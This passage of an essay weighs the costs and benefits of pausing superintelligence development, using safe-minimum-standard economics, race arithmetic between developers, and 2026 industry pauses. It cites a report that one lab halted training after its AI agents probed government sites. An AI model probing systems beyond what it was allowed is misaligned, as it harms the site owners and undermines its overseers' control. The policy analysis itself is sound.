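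Whether the cost of delay is intolerable depends first on what counts as a cost. Some of the people who die during the delay would have lived many more years if superintelligence had launched early. But nobody loses anything compared with life today, because those people would also have died if superintelligence had never been invented. Bishop's formula supports the comparison with an early launch, since it counts the forgone benefits of development as a cost. That seems right here too, because a government that withholds a working cure does impose a cost on the patients.

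Delay also affects people very unequally. A healthy 30-year-old with a 0.2 percent chance of dying in the next two years gains from a delay that cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. An 85-year-old with a 20 percent chance of dying may lose a lot from the same delay. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch. Hampicke wanted richer people to compensate those who bear the cost of conservation, but nobody can compensate people who die waiting for a cure.

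A government could still reduce the harm caused by delay. Ciriacy-Wantrup looked for the cheapest way to meet his standard, which here might mean releasing specialised medical AI while holding back the general system. If medical AI would produce many of the cures anyway, a two-year delay looks tolerable even for most older people. If only superintelligence could produce them, the arguments for and against delay are much more evenly balanced.

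### The cost of falling behind

AI developers have already had to decide how much delay they will accept. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In effect, Anthropic adopted an exception like the one in the safe minimum standard, treating the loss of its competitive position as an intolerable cost.

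Much of that cost is private. Suppose a developer pauses for a year and loses $20 billion in profit. If a rival gains $17 billion of it, and customers lose $1 billion because the rival's product is slightly worse, society loses only $4 billion. The cost clause should cover only the $4 billion, just as Bishop counted only the extra cost of getting oil from outside the condor's habitat. A company that decides for itself when a pause is too expensive will naturally count its own $20 billion loss.

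Falling behind can also have a real social cost if the rival is less careful. Suppose a careful developer's system would carry a 2 percent risk of existential catastrophe and its rival's would carry 6 percent. If the careful developer has a 70 percent chance of finishing first, the total risk is

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% = 3.2%.

Suppose the developer pauses for a year, which halves the risk from its own system but lowers its chance of finishing first to 40 percent. The total risk rises to 4 percent, so under maxipok it should not pause alone. If its lead were large enough to pause and still keep its 70 percent chance, the total risk would fall to 2.5 percent, and it should pause. This supports a condition like Anthropic's, at least for a developer that really is safer than its rivals.

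But every developer can make the same argument. If two companies each believe that the other is three times as dangerous, neither will pause, and at least one is wrong. The argument is more persuasive when the rival is a dictatorship that might use AI to make its power permanent, which is one of Amodei's main worries. Even then, it justifies staying ahead of the dictatorship, but not racing against other companies in the same country.

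Pausing together avoids much of this loss. If both developers in the example pause and halve their risks, the total risk falls to 1.6 percent and neither loses its place. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres were idle. The pause would still delay cures and economic growth, but nobody would have to keep going merely because others were.

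The pauses of 2026 show that a leading developer can pause training briefly without an agreement. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and still announced the release of Astra on September 1. Later that month it paused training again, with no end date. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The second pause is closer to a safe minimum standard than a fixed two-week break is, because it lasts until the company meets a condition. But OpenAI decides when it has met the condition, and a pause of a few weeks is little evidence of whether it could sustain one of two years.

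Amodei has called for "an extra year or two", although he rejects a halt to AI development. A delay that long is close to the two-year example, so it could be worthwhile for people now alive if it lowered the risk of extinction by one or two percentage points. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces that risk. Better safety techniques could also lead developers to launch sooner instead of more safely. Binder found that selfish actors who value their own survival would accept more risk than is rational for humanity, and warned that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk.

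An agreement could combine a safety condition with an expiry date. Governments might suspend the most dangerous training for two years, let any developer resume early if independent inspectors found its safeguards adequate, and require a new vote to extend the suspension. The safety condition would serve the purpose of the safe minimum standard, and the vote would make it harder for a temporary pause to become permanent. At each vote, governments would also have to decide openly whether waiting another year would sacrifice too much.
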